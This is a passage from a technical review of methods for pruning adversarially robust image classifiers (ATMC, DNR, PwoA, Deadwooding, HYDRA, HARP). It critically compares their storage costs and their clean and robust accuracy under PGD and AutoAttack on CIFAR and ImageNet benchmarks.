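ATMC is meant to produce a small file, so the comparison includes file size as well as robust accuracy at a given density. ResNet34 has about 21.3 million weights, which take 681 million bits at 32 bits each. At 0.5% density, 106,400 nonzero weights remain. At 8 bits each, they take 0.85 million bits, a reduction by a factor of 800.

This count leaves out the positions of the nonzeros. A device that receives 106,400 values also needs to know where in the network each one belongs. If a share $p$ of the entries is nonzero and their positions follow no pattern, even the best code needs an average of

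$$\log_2\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1-p}{p}\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits per nonzero to record them. For $p=0.005$ this comes to $7.64+1.44\approx9.1$ bits, so the positions take up more space than the values.

The tables of levels also take up space. Gui and colleagues' definition of model size includes quantization thresholds, presumably these tables, but the figure of 0.85 million bits leaves them out. ResNet34 normally has 37 weight layers, so the three-way split gives 111 matrices. If every matrix had 256 levels of 32 bits each, the tables would take 0.91 million bits. This is an upper limit, because matrices with few nonzeros need fewer levels.

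| What the count includes | Million bits | Reduction from dense 32-bit network |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit values | 0.85 | 800 times |
| 8-bit values and positions | 1.82 | 375 times |
| 8-bit values, positions and full tables | 2.73 | 250 times |
| 32-bit values | 3.40 | 200 times |
| 32-bit values and positions | 4.37 | 156 times |

Quantization therefore saves less space than it appears to. Going from 32 to 8 bits cuts the storage for the weight values to a quarter, and Gui and colleagues describe the 8-bit models as a quarter of the size. The 8-bit network is smaller by a factor of only 2.4 when positions are included, and 1.6 with full tables. HYDRA's further fourfold compression from 8-bit quantization is also smaller once positions are counted.

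Even these figures slightly favour ATMC, because they count position bits as if the nonzeros were in a plain sparse matrix. In a square layer, $U$, $V$ and $C$ together have three times as many entries as $W$. If the nonzeros are spread evenly over all three matrices, each position takes about 10.7 bits instead of 9.1.

Ren and colleagues made the same point about ordinary networks and reported sizes with and without the weights' positions. Their compressed AlexNet had 2.25 million weights, which took 1.06 megabytes without positions and 2.45 megabytes with them. For a LeNet-5 with 2,570 weights, positions roughly tripled the size, from 0.89 to 2.73 kilobytes. Positions take up a larger share of the storage when each weight's value needs fewer bits.

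Storing weight positions matters most when ATMC is compared with a compact dense network, which stores none. The February draft compared ATMC with adversarially trained versions of several such networks on CIFAR-10. The smallest ShuffleNetV1, with 57,597 weights, reached 58.6% robust accuracy under the three-step attack. With 64,691 weights, AP reached 54.9% and 32-bit ATMC reached 60.8%. But positions bring the ATMC network to at least 2.7 million bits, compared with 1.8 million for ShuffleNetV1 at the same precision. A smaller ATMC network, with 22,161 weights and about 1 million bits, reached 53.7%, so ATMC and ShuffleNetV1 would probably have similar robust accuracy at equal storage.

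With more storage, ATMC had the higher robust accuracy. At 0.5% density, it reached 67.0% with about 4.4 million bits, including weight positions. A ShuffleNetV1 with 216,672 weights reached 63.4% with 6.9 million bits.

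## DNR and PwoA: changing when ADMM prunes and what it trains on

R-ADMM requires adversarial training of the dense network before its ADMM rounds and adversarial retraining afterwards. Two later methods try to reduce this work. *A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs* (Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues, 2020) introduced dynamic network rewiring (DNR), which drops most of ADMM and prunes during a single adversarial training run. *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (Jian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced PwoA, which prunes an already trained robust network using only unmodified images. PwoA keeps all of ADMM but gets its robustness from a different training loss.

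### DNR's loss has a penalty but no multiplier

A DNR network starts from random weights and stays sparse throughout training. A mask $m_l$ holds the removed weights of layer $l$ at zero, and training minimizes

$$J_{\text{tot}}=\beta\left[J(x)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_l\|\theta_l\odot m_l-z_l\|_2^2\right]+(1-\beta)\,J(\hat{x}).$$

Here $J$ is the masked network's classification loss, $x$ is a clean image and $\hat{x}$ is the same image perturbed by PGD. The clean loss is meant to preserve clean accuracy, and the adversarial loss is meant to preserve robust accuracy. Kundu and colleagues weight them equally, with $\beta=0.5$, whereas R-ADMM's objective contains only the adversarial loss.

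The quadratic term looks like ADMM's penalty but has a different effect. DNR sets $z$ equal to the masked weights at the start of every epoch, so the two copies of the weights are equal whenever ADMM would update its multiplier. The multiplier therefore stays at zero, as it does in 32-bit ATMC, and Kundu and colleagues leave it out. In R-ADMM, the penalty draws unwanted weights towards zero before the final cut. In DNR, those weights are already zero, and the penalty only holds the others near their values from the start of the epoch. Kundu and colleagues say that this discourages changes to large weights, but it penalizes the same change in a small weight equally.

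### How weights return and layer shares shift

DNR takes its pruning rule from a method that Dettmers and Zettlemoyer developed in 2019 for ordinary networks. The rule uses momentum, a running average of each weight's gradient. At the end of every epoch, DNR updates the mask in four steps:

1. **Score the layers.** Work out each layer's share of the network's total momentum.
2. **Remove weights.** In each layer, set a fraction $p$ of the remaining weights to zero, starting with the smallest.
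3. **Regrow weights.** Reactivate the same total number, dividing them between layers by momentum share. Within a layer, choose the zero weights with the largest momentum.
4. **Reset the copy.** Set $z$ to the new masked weights.

Suppose two layers keep 100 weights each and $p=0.5$. DNR removes 50 from each. If the layers have 70% and 30% of the momentum, it regrows 70 weights in the first and 30 in the second, leaving 120 and 80. The total is still 200, so the network meets its sparsity target after every epoch and needs no final pruning step. The fraction $p$ starts at 0.5 and falls linearly towards zero, so the mask changes less as training proceeds.

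Momentum takes over one role of the ADMM multiplier by letting a removed weight return if the loss keeps pushing it away from zero. The gradients come from the combined loss, so robustness influences which weights return. But at the setting of 0.9 that Kundu and colleagues used, momentum mostly reflects the last ten or so batches, whereas the multiplier adds up disagreement over all the rounds. A regrown weight also restarts from zero and has one epoch, about 390 updates on CIFAR-10, to outgrow the smallest weights in its layer before the next removal.

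DNR can also prune channels, the slices of a layer's weights that each apply to one input channel. It removes the channels with the smallest sums of squared weights and regrows those with the largest momentum.

### DNR against R-ADMM

Kundu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, 170 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 60 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels. They used only clean images for the first five epochs, and they report no training times in hours. An update takes about as long as in dense adversarial training, because ordinary hardware gains little speed from scattered zeros. The time saved therefore comes from skipping the other stages.

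For comparison, they ran R-ADMM with pretraining, followed by 30 epochs of ADMM and then masked retraining, which supports the three-stage reading of the 2019 paper. One version used layer budgets tuned in advance, and the other removed nearly the same share of weights from every layer except the first. The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under seven-step PGD at 8/255.

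| Network | Method | Sparsity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | R-ADMM, uniform budgets | 94.9 | 83.87 | 32.87 |
| VGG-16 | R-ADMM, tuned budgets | 94.0 | 86.34 | 40.62 |
| VGG-16 | DNR without the penalty | 95 | 87.01 | 40.62 |
| VGG-16 | DNR | 95.2 | 86.74 | 43.21 |
| ResNet-18 | R-ADMM, uniform budgets | 94.9 | 86.10 | 42.24 |
| ResNet-18 | R-ADMM, tuned budgets | 93.2 | 87.15 | 46.57 |
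| ResNet-18 | DNR without the penalty | 95 | 87.45 | 45.33 |
| ResNet-18 | DNR | 95.4 | 87.32 | 47.35 |

Layer budgets made the largest difference. Tuning them raised R-ADMM's robust accuracy by 7.8 points on VGG-16 and 4.3 on ResNet-18, though the tuned networks were also slightly less sparse. DNR beat tuned R-ADMM by only 2.6 points on VGG-16 and 0.8 on ResNet-18, but it has the practical advantage of finding uneven budgets automatically. HARP, a later method, optimizes the budgets directly.

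The rows without the penalty are the closest measure of ADMM's contribution to DNR. Without it, DNR was level with tuned R-ADMM on VGG-16 and 1.2 points behind on ResNet-18, so the penalty seems to account for DNR's whole lead. The penalty also helped when Kundu and colleagues removed half the weights by channel pruning, adding 1.1 points on VGG-16 and 2.4 on ResNet-18.

These gains are surprisingly large for such a weak penalty. Its coefficient, $\rho=0.0001$ halved by $\beta$, is a tenth of the ordinary weight decay coefficient in the same runs. Even at the starting learning rate of 0.1, the penalty could undo only about 2% of a weight's movement over an epoch. The choice of epoch may matter more. The reported results come from the epoch with the highest clean accuracy on the test set, and in adversarial training robust accuracy often falls late in the run while clean accuracy is still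 rising. Two otherwise similar runs can therefore differ by a few points depending on the epoch chosen. All four comparisons favour the penalty, so some benefit is plausible, but confirming it would take repeated runs.

At about 95% sparsity, DNR lost little accuracy relative to dense networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, the sparse VGG-16 slightly outperformed the dense one, with 51.7% clean and 14.5% robust accuracy compared with 50.9% and 13.9%. Channel pruning preserved accuracy on that dataset only when it removed less than a third of the weights.

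Kundu and colleagues also varied the number of PGD steps and the perturbation limit. Robust accuracy fell as the attacks got stronger, as expected, but they did not use AutoAttack. A journal version, *Toward Adversary-aware Non-iterative Model Pruning through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs* (Kundu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), adds random Gaussian noise to the remaining weights to make the network more robust. Piras and colleagues classify DNR as an ADMM method, but the classification is loose because DNR drops the multiplier and replaces the projection with a momentum rule.

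### PwoA's loss terms

Jian and colleagues had a different situation in mind: someone downloads a robust network that others trained at great expense and wants to prune it cheaply. PwoA solves

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda L_D(\theta)+L_H(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\theta_l\|_0\le k_l\ \text{for every layer } l.$$

The first term is a distillation loss, which trains one network to copy another's outputs:

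$$L_D=\tau^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\sigma\!\left(\frac{h_\theta(x)}{\tau}\right),\ \sigma\!\left(\frac{T(x)}{\tau}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $T(x)$ contains the dense robust network's class scores, and $h_\theta(x)$ contains the pruned network's. The softmax function $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities, and the KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The temperature $\tau$, which Jian and colleagues set to 30, flattens the probabilities so that small differences between unlikely classes still affect the divergence.

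At so high a temperature, the loss is close to a plain squared error. If $\Delta_c$ is the difference between the two networks' scores for class $c$, $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average difference and there are $K$ classes, then

$$L_D\approx\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}(\Delta_c-\bar{\Delta})^2.$$

The pruned network thus has to reproduce the relative scores of all the classes, not only the correct answer. The formula no longer contains the temperature, which probably explains why Jian and colleagues gained nothing from tuning it further.

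The distillation term is meant to preserve the original dense network's robustness, although it does not include scores on perturbed images. It probably works because the pruned network starts as an exact copy of the original, with a distillation loss of zero, so training only has to limit how far it drifts as weights are removed.

The second term comes from earlier work on robustness without adversarial training. It uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence:

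$$L_H=\lambda_x\sum_l\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_l)-\lambda_y\sum_l\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z_l)$$

$X$ stands for the images, $Y$ for their labels and $Z_l$ for the outputs of layer $l$. Lowering the first sum makes the layers less sensitive to details of the image, including small perturbations. Raising the second preserves the information needed to identify the class. For a batch of $n$ images, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(X,Z)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_XHK_ZH)}{(n-1)^2},\qquad H=I-\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}.$$

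The matrix $K_X$ contains the pixel similarity of each pair of images, $K_Z$ contains the similarity of the layer's outputs for each pair, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The estimate is large when images that look alike also produce similar outputs.

### ADMM inside PwoA

PwoA runs the standard ADMM steps with the multiplier update in its consistent form. After 50 epochs of pruning, it keeps the largest weights in each layer, removing the same share from every layer. It then fine-tunes the remaining weights with the same loss for 100 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on MNIST.

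The penalty parameter $\rho$ starts at 0.01 and grows by a factor of 1.35 at each ADMM update until it reaches 1, which takes 16 increases. Jian and colleagues apparently update the sparse copy every three epochs, so the penalty would reach its maximum near the end of pruning. A similar schedule helped Lee and colleagues with ordinary networks. The scaled multiplier should shrink by the same factor whenever $\rho$ grows, but the description omits this step. Without it, each increase in $\rho$ also strengthens the multiplier's accumulated effect.

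### What the new loss preserves

Jian and colleagues tested a LeNet on MNIST, and a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34-10 on the CIFAR datasets. They pruned at most 93.75% of the weights, which still leaves the WideResNet with nearly three million. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method, PGD, a C&W attack and AutoAttack.

The table shows how much the choice of loss matters for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10. ADMM pruned the network in every row. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent. The dense network had 88.24% clean accuracy and 52.61% robust accuracy.

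| Loss during pruning and fine-tuning | 75% sparsity | 87.5% sparsity | 93.75% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification loss | 93.59 / 0.00 | 93.27 / 0.00 | 92.87 / 0.00 |
| Distillation | 88.69 / 48.26 | 88.40 / 44.87 | 88.30 / 42.01 |
| Distillation and HSIC (PwoA) | 88.51 / 49.03 | 88.66 / 46.09 | 88.51 / 43.33 |

With ordinary classification loss, the network became more accurate on clean images but lost all its robustness, so ADMM alone does not protect robustness. Distillation preserved most of it. HSIC added about one point and helped at all three sparsities on all three datasets. However, Jian and colleagues reported the best settings they found for each combination of losses, which favours the version with more settings to tune. A single run also can't show how much the result varies between runs, though they argue that 150 epochs of random batches make repeated runs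 unnecessary.

Adding even a small amount of ordinary classification loss to PwoA reduced robustness. Without it, PwoA had a clean accuracy of 60.9% and a robust accuracy of 26.4% under AutoAttack at 8/255, on CIFAR-100 at 75% sparsity. Adding classification loss with a weight of 0.1 raised clean accuracy to 65.0% but lowered robust accuracy to 22.5%, and a weight of 1 gave 78.7% and 0.1%. Training on the true labels leads the network to rely on patterns that help on clean images but are easy to attack.

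PwoA's MNIST results also cast doubt on R-ADMM's. At a perturbation limit of 0.3, PwoA's LeNet with 93.75% sparsity had a robust accuracy of about 94.4% under both twenty-step PGD and the C&W attack, but only 77.2% under AutoAttack. R-ADMM's networks may not have the same weakness, because PwoA trains differently, but the agreement that Ye and colleagues found between PGD and C&W is weaker evidence of robustness than it seemed.

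### PwoA against R-ADMM and small dense networks

The main comparison puts R-ADMM at a serious disadvantage. R-ADMM normally trains on adversarial examples throughout, but Jian and colleagues replaced only 20% of the training images with adversarial examples for every method, to make training times similar. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 75% sparsity, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 43.3% for R-ADMM and 51.1% for PwoA. R-ADMM took 12 hours on one GPU, and PwoA took 17.

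A fairer test used only adversarial examples, again at 75% sparsity. PwoA was both faster and more robust than R-ADMM and HYDRA on every combination of network and dataset except a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. Jian and colleagues also found that R-ADMM and HYDRA needed four to seven times as much training time to match the robustness PwoA reached without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100, they never matched it. All three methods start from the same robust network, so the time spent training that network does not affect the comparison.

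PwoA's advantage shrinks as sparsity increases. Between 75% and 93.75% sparsity on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 0.7 points for R-ADMM with 20% adversarial examples. It fell by 2.6 points for PwoA with the same mixture and by 5.7 points for PwoA without adversarial examples. Apparently, the dense network's outputs on clean images can replace adversarial examples well only while the pruned network can still imitate the dense one closely. The trend continues at 99% sparsity, beyond the range Jian and colleagues tested, where Piras and colleagues found PwoA well behind R-ADMM.

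Jian and colleagues also trained narrower WideResNets from scratch, with about as many weights as the pruned ones. At a sixteenth of the original weights, PwoA's networks had accuracy under AutoAttack 10.5 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 points higher on CIFAR-100. But the narrow networks trained on ordinary PGD examples, while PwoA's dense teacher was trained with LBGAT, a stronger form of adversarial training, which may explain some of the gap.

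None of these experiments measures what ADMM contributes. PwoA and R-ADMM both use it, so it cannot explain the difference between them. PwoA was also compared with APD, which combines distillation with a proximal gradient method. On ResNet-18 at 75% sparsity, PwoA had 49.6% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255, against 45.6% for APD. But APD's teacher isn't robust, which could account for the entire four-point gap. A direct test of ADMM would be to prune the same robust network by magnitude, then fine-tune it with PwoA's loss for all 150 epochs. Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports attributing PwoA's gains to distillation and, to a small extent, HSIC.

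### Deadwooding and newer work

Kaur, Fioretto and Salekin (2022), in *Deadwooding*, used a Lagrangian dual method instead of ADMM. Deadwooding has no sparse copy of the network and, instead of one multiplier per weight, only two: $\lambda_p$ for the size limit and $\lambda_a$ for robustness. It learns a mask $b$ with entries between 0 and 1 by minimizing

$$L(b\odot\theta)+\lambda_a L_{\text{adv}}(b\odot\theta)+\lambda_p\left|\|b\|_2-k\right|.$$

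After each epoch, both multipliers grow in proportion to how much the network violates their constraints. These updates continue until enough mask entries fall below a threshold, and Deadwooding then removes the corresponding weights. The sparsity limit applies to the network as a whole, so different layers can keep different fractions of their weights.

During pruning, $L_{\text{adv}}$ uses no adversarial examples. For each image it equals one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, which is small when the network is confident. Kaur and colleagues use confidence as a stand-in for distance from the decision boundary, but scaling up the output scores raises confidence without moving the boundary, and can make PGD fail. Fine-tuning then combines distillation, ordinary classification loss and examples from single-step attacks of varying size.

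Deadwooding's reported results are excellent but hard to trust. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, it had 80.9% clean accuracy and 53.1% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, slightly above the dense network's 51.9%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 60.5%, seven points higher than under PGD. HYDRA's also rose, from 41.7% under PGD to 56.7% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, so accuracy under it should not be this much higher at the same perturbation limit. The evaluation was probably flawed, and the figures provide little evidence for or against replacing ADMM.

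A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no new method that combines ADMM with an adversarial loss. Recent papers still use the older methods as baselines. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) constrains the weight matrices so that they don't amplify some changes in their input far more than others. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, this method's robust accuracy was up to 8.7 points higher than an ADMM baseline's and up to 10.7 points higher than ATMC's. The advantage was clearest at high sparsity.

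## HYDRA's comparison: ADMM against learned importance scores

R-ADMM and PwoA both finish by deleting the smallest weights in each layer, so Piras and colleagues classify them as magnitude methods, with ADMM as the solver that prepares the network for pruning. In *On Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020), the first draft of the HYDRA paper, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues argued that weight size is the wrong criterion for pruning a robust network. HYDRA learns which weights to keep, and it beat R-ADMM in every comparison they reported. Those comparisons provide much less evidence on whether ADMM beats plain magnitude pruning, because the two never appear in the same experiment.

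### Why small weights might matter

A weight's size doesn't determine how much removing it raises the adversarial loss. Ranking by size also gives a given network the same mask whether the aim is clean accuracy or robustness. If some small weights contribute a lot to robustness, a method that prunes by size at the end may remove them, however carefully it trained the network beforehand.

Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, with 95.0% clean accuracy and no robustness, and searched for the best half of its weights to delete. The remaining half had 43.5% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 51.9% for an adversarially trained dense network. So a mask can provide a good deal of robustness by itself, at least at 50% sparsity, where the search has far more freedom than at 99%.

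The HYDRA paper also plots which weights of an adversarially trained VGG-16 survived at 99% sparsity. HYDRA removed some of the large weights that magnitude pruning keeps and kept smaller ones in their place. But it also removed many of the smallest weights, so magnitude pruning seems to choose wrongly mainly among weights of intermediate size.

This is good evidence against ranking the *pretrained* weights by size. It is less direct evidence against ADMM, which changes the weights before ranking them and can keep the one that started out smaller, as the two-weight example showed. A plot of the pretrained sizes of the weights that R-ADMM keeps would show how often this happens in a real network, but neither the R-ADMM paper nor the HYDRA paper has one.

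### How HYDRA learns its mask

HYDRA starts from a robust dense network, freezes its weights and gives each weight a trainable importance score. Each forward pass uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, as many as the sparsity limit allows. The backward pass uses the adversarial loss to update every score, including those of weights currently switched off. A switched-off weight's score rises when a first-order estimate indicates that restoring the weight would lower the loss. After 20 epochs, HYDRA fixes the mask and trains the remaining weights adversarially, as in prune-then-fine-tune.

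HYDRA's scores start out proportional to the weights, so the search begins at the magnitude-pruning mask. At 90% sparsity, this starting point gave VGG-16 a robust accuracy of 49.5%, compared with 48.8% for magnitude pruning and about 45% for HYDRA with random starting scores. At 99% sparsity, the corresponding figures were 41.7%, 34.3% and 36 to 37%. Weight magnitude is therefore a useful first guess even for a robust network, and HYDRA improves robust accuracy by correcting it.

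The corrections greatly improve accuracy before any weights change. At 99% sparsity, the magnitude mask alone leaves VGG-16 at 10% accuracy, the same as always predicting one class. After the score search, still without fine-tuning, the network reaches 66.8% clean and 35.8% robust accuracy, slightly better than magnitude pruning with fine-tuning. Extra weight training cannot explain this gain, but it could explain most of R-ADMM's.

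### The matched test on VGG-16

Sehwag and colleagues compared HYDRA with R-ADMM by pruning the same VGG-16 with each method. They had trained the network using Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and before pruning it had 79.4% clean accuracy and 44.2% robust accuracy. Their standard test for CIFAR-10 is fifty-step PGD at 8/255 with ten restarts, a stronger attack than Ye and colleagues used. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent; the last column gives the differences in percentage points.

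| Sparsity | R-ADMM | HYDRA | HYDRA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76.3 / 44.4 | 76.6 / 45.1 | 0.3 / 0.7 |
| 95% | 72.9 / 43.6 | 74.0 / 44.7 | 1.1 / 1.1 |
| 99% | 55.2 / 34.1 | 59.9 / 37.9 | 4.7 / 3.8 |

R-ADMM performs well up to 95% sparsity. At 95%, it keeps practically all of the dense network's robust accuracy, although clean accuracy drops by 6.5 points. HYDRA leads by only 0.7 and 1.1 points, which another training run could plausibly erase.

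At 99% sparsity, both methods lose a lot of accuracy, but R-ADMM loses more. The 3.8-point gap between them is several times the sampling error for 10,000 test images. This fits the objection, since a poor choice of weights should matter more when only 1% of them remain.

R-ADMM also needed more computation. Its pruning stage took 100 epochs, compared with HYDRA's 20. Over the whole pipeline, it needed 1.36 times as much computation, which matches a total of 300 epochs against 220 if pretraining and fine-tuning take 100 epochs each. HYDRA freezes the weights during its pruning stage, so under the same assumption R-ADMM trained its weights for 300 epochs and HYDRA for 200, but R-ADMM's network was less accurate.

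### Six more architectures

The submitted version of Sehwag and colleagues' paper included R-ADMM in only one table. One anonymous NeurIPS reviewer called magnitude pruning a weak baseline and wanted ADMM as the main comparison, because it also includes robust training in the pruning step. Another reviewer asked for more modern networks than VGG-16. Sehwag and colleagues responded with results for six more architectures, all on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity. The table lists these networks in order of HYDRA's lead in robust accuracy. Accuracies are in per cent, and robust accuracy is again measured under PGD at 8/255.

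| Network | Clean, R-ADMM | Clean, HYDRA | Robust, R-ADMM | Robust, HYDRA | Lead in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 68.8 | 71.8 | 41.5 | 44.4 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.1 | 73.9 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 3.1 |
| WideResNet-28-2 | 48.3 | 54.2 | 30.9 | 34.1 | 3.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 58.7 | 69.0 | 36.1 | 41.6 | 5.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 53.4 | 66.7 | 33.8 | 40.1 | 6.3 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 10.0 | 39.7 | 10.0 | 26.4 | 16.4 |

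Excluding MobileNet-v2, HYDRA leads ADMM by an average of 4.2 points in robust accuracy and 7.5 points in clean accuracy. It leads every time, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even if each figure comes from a single run.

On MobileNet-v2, a compact network for phones, R-ADMM ended at chance level, as the smallest LeNets did when trained from scratch. Having too few weights can't be the whole reason, because R-ADMM reached 30.9% robust accuracy on WideResNet-28-2 with fewer. Keeping 1% of the weights leaves 23,000 of the roughly 2.3 million in MobileNet-v2's usual CIFAR-10 form, and 15,000 of the roughly 1.5 million in WideResNet-28-2.

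The layout of MobileNet-v2 is a more likely cause. Many of its layers are depthwise convolutions, which give each channel its own filter of just nine weights. If only 1% of the weights in such a layer remain, at most 9% of its channels can keep any, and the rest carry no signal. A uniform layer budget is therefore especially damaging to this network. HYDRA still reached 26.4% under the same kind of budget, so learned scores evidently cope better with it, but 99% uniform sparsity is an odd target for a network that is already compact.

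### The magnitude baseline and a coincidence

HYDRA's main baseline, magnitude pruning followed by adversarial fine-tuning, comes from the same group's 2019 paper, *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*. That paper presented it as an advantage that the pruning rule ignores the training objective, as long as pretraining and fine-tuning both use the robust objective. A year later, HYDRA treated this as a drawback.

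The two papers mostly differ in how far they prune. The main results of the 2019 paper go up to 90% sparsity. At that level, VGG-16 had a robust accuracy of 39.8% under ten-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.3% for the dense network, and clean accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.4%. In the later experiments, HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning on VGG-16 was only 0.7 points at 90% sparsity, and magnitude pruning performed badly only at higher sparsity.

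At 99% sparsity, the magnitude-pruned VGG-16 in the HYDRA paper had 63.2% clean accuracy and 34.1% robust accuracy. R-ADMM's robust accuracy on VGG-16 at that sparsity was also 34.1%, so a reader comparing the two tables could easily conclude that ADMM adds no robustness over magnitude pruning and lowers clean accuracy by eight points.

Magnitude pruning and R-ADMM both ended at 34.1% robust accuracy by coincidence, since they started from different pretrained networks. Sehwag and colleagues trained the network used for magnitude pruning with 500,000 additional images carrying machine-generated labels. That network had a robust accuracy of 51.9% before pruning and lost 17.8 points, while the one in the R-ADMM test started at 44.2% and lost 10.1. These losses aren't directly comparable either, because the training recipe affects how much pruning changes robust accuracy. At 90% sparsity, HYDRA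 lost 2.4 points with the extra images and gained 0.9 without them.

HYDRA has results under both recipes, however, so it can serve as a rough common baseline. The table gives its lead in robust accuracy on VGG-16, in percentage points.

| Sparsity | Over R-ADMM, no extra images | Over magnitude pruning, extra images |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 3.8 | 7.6 |

If HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning were the same without the extra images, R-ADMM would be level with magnitude pruning at 90% sparsity, about two points ahead at 95% and nearly four ahead at 99%. Using ratios instead of differences reduces the lead at 99% to about three points. These figures are guesses based on an untested assumption, and they don't show what causes the difference. R-ADMM had 100 more epochs of adversarial training than the magnitude baseline, which may account for some or all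 of it. The HYDRA paper doesn't directly compare ADMM with prune-then-fine-tune, so the appendix by Ye and colleagues, which reports an average lead of 0.7 points for filter pruning, is more direct evidence.

Small weights also matter for clean accuracy. Under ordinary training, VGG-16 at 99% sparsity reached 90.4% clean accuracy with HYDRA, compared with 86.1% with magnitude pruning. One reviewer noted that clean and robust accuracy rise and fall together across the methods, so a generally better pruning method might do as well as one designed for robustness. The same reviewer wanted the effect of the pruning algorithm separated from that of the loss. The comparison with R-ADMM comes closest to doing this, because HYDRA and R-ADMM both optimize an adversarial loss while pruning.

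### What can be said for ADMM

R-ADMM might have done better in these tests with a different penalty parameter $\rho$, because the best value can change a great deal with sparsity, as it did for Lee and colleagues. If the HYDRA comparison used the single setting that Ye and colleagues published, R-ADMM was probably mistuned for some of the seven networks. The six later tests were also run in response to reviewers, which usually leaves little time to tune a competitor's method. Tuning would probably matter most for the failure on MobileNet-v2 and the large gaps on GoogLeNet and ResNet-18.

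HYDRA is also sensitive to the scale of its starting scores. Before fine-tuning, its VGG-16 at 99% sparsity had a robust accuracy of 35.8% with the right scale and 31.6% without it. But Sehwag and colleagues used the same settings for all their networks, so HYDRA's advantage did not come from tuning each architecture separately.

Another limitation is that each method removes the same share of weights from every layer. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) found in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* that both methods improve when the share varies between layers. Using a uniform share therefore lowers both methods' scores without obviously favouring either, except perhaps on a network like MobileNet-v2.

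ADMM's clearest remaining advantage may be in filter pruning, which requires changing only the projection. When Sehwag and colleagues extended HYDRA to filters, VGG-16 fell to 18.3% clean and 16.7% robust accuracy at a pruning ratio of 90%, and magnitude pruning did about as badly. Yet in the earlier *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, magnitude pruning reached 69.0% and 41.6% at the same nominal ratio by removing filters in 40 steps, with five epochs of adversarial training after each. The later results are so much lower that they probably reflect removing the filters all at once more than how they were chosen.

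Magnitude-based pruning of single weights still fell short of HYDRA when done gradually. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and PGD at 4/255, pruning in several steps raised its robust accuracy from 19.6% to 19.9% at 95% sparsity but lowered it from 9.8% to 8.4% at 99%. HYDRA reached 21.4% and 13.0%, respectively. The experiment did not include R-ADMM, although the meta-reviewer of Sehwag and colleagues' paper had asked for the strongest possible baseline throughout.

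## HARP's tests: extreme sparsity and uneven layer budgets

HARP (holistic adversarially robust pruning), which Zhao and Wressnegger presented at the ICLR conference in 2023, learns how many weights each layer should keep as well as which ones. Like HYDRA, it freezes the weights of a robust dense network and trains an importance score for each. It also trains a density for each layer, and adds a penalty to the adversarial loss while the network as a whole is over its limit:

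$$\gamma\,\max\left\{\frac{\text{weights kept}}{\text{weights allowed}}-1,\ 0\right\}$$

HARP raises the factor $\gamma$ in steps, so the search emphasizes robustness first and size later. No layer's density can fall below a tenth of the target density. HARP fixes the mask after 20 epochs, then adversarially fine-tunes the network for 100 epochs.

HARP doesn't use ADMM, but Zhao and Wressnegger compared it with R-ADMM. They tested at higher sparsity than the HYDRA paper did, used ImageNet as well as small images, and measured robustness with AutoAttack. They also gave R-ADMM uneven layer budgets, which improved it greatly.

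### R-ADMM at 99% and 99.9% sparsity

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for networks trained on PGD examples. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, both in per cent.

| Network | Sparsity | R-ADMM | HYDRA | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0% (dense) | 82.89 / 45.30 | same network | same network |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 71.42 / 37.64 | 75.53 / 40.89 | 80.13 / 45.58 |
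| ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 26.39 / 18.80 | 34.55 / 23.97 | 63.80 / 34.32 |
| VGG-16 | 0% (dense) | 79.68 / 42.12 | same network | same network |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 62.28 / 32.21 | 67.33 / 36.15 | 78.21 / 42.48 |
| VGG-16 | 99.9% | 21.28 / 16.29 | 23.41 / 19.74 | 59.44 / 32.16 |

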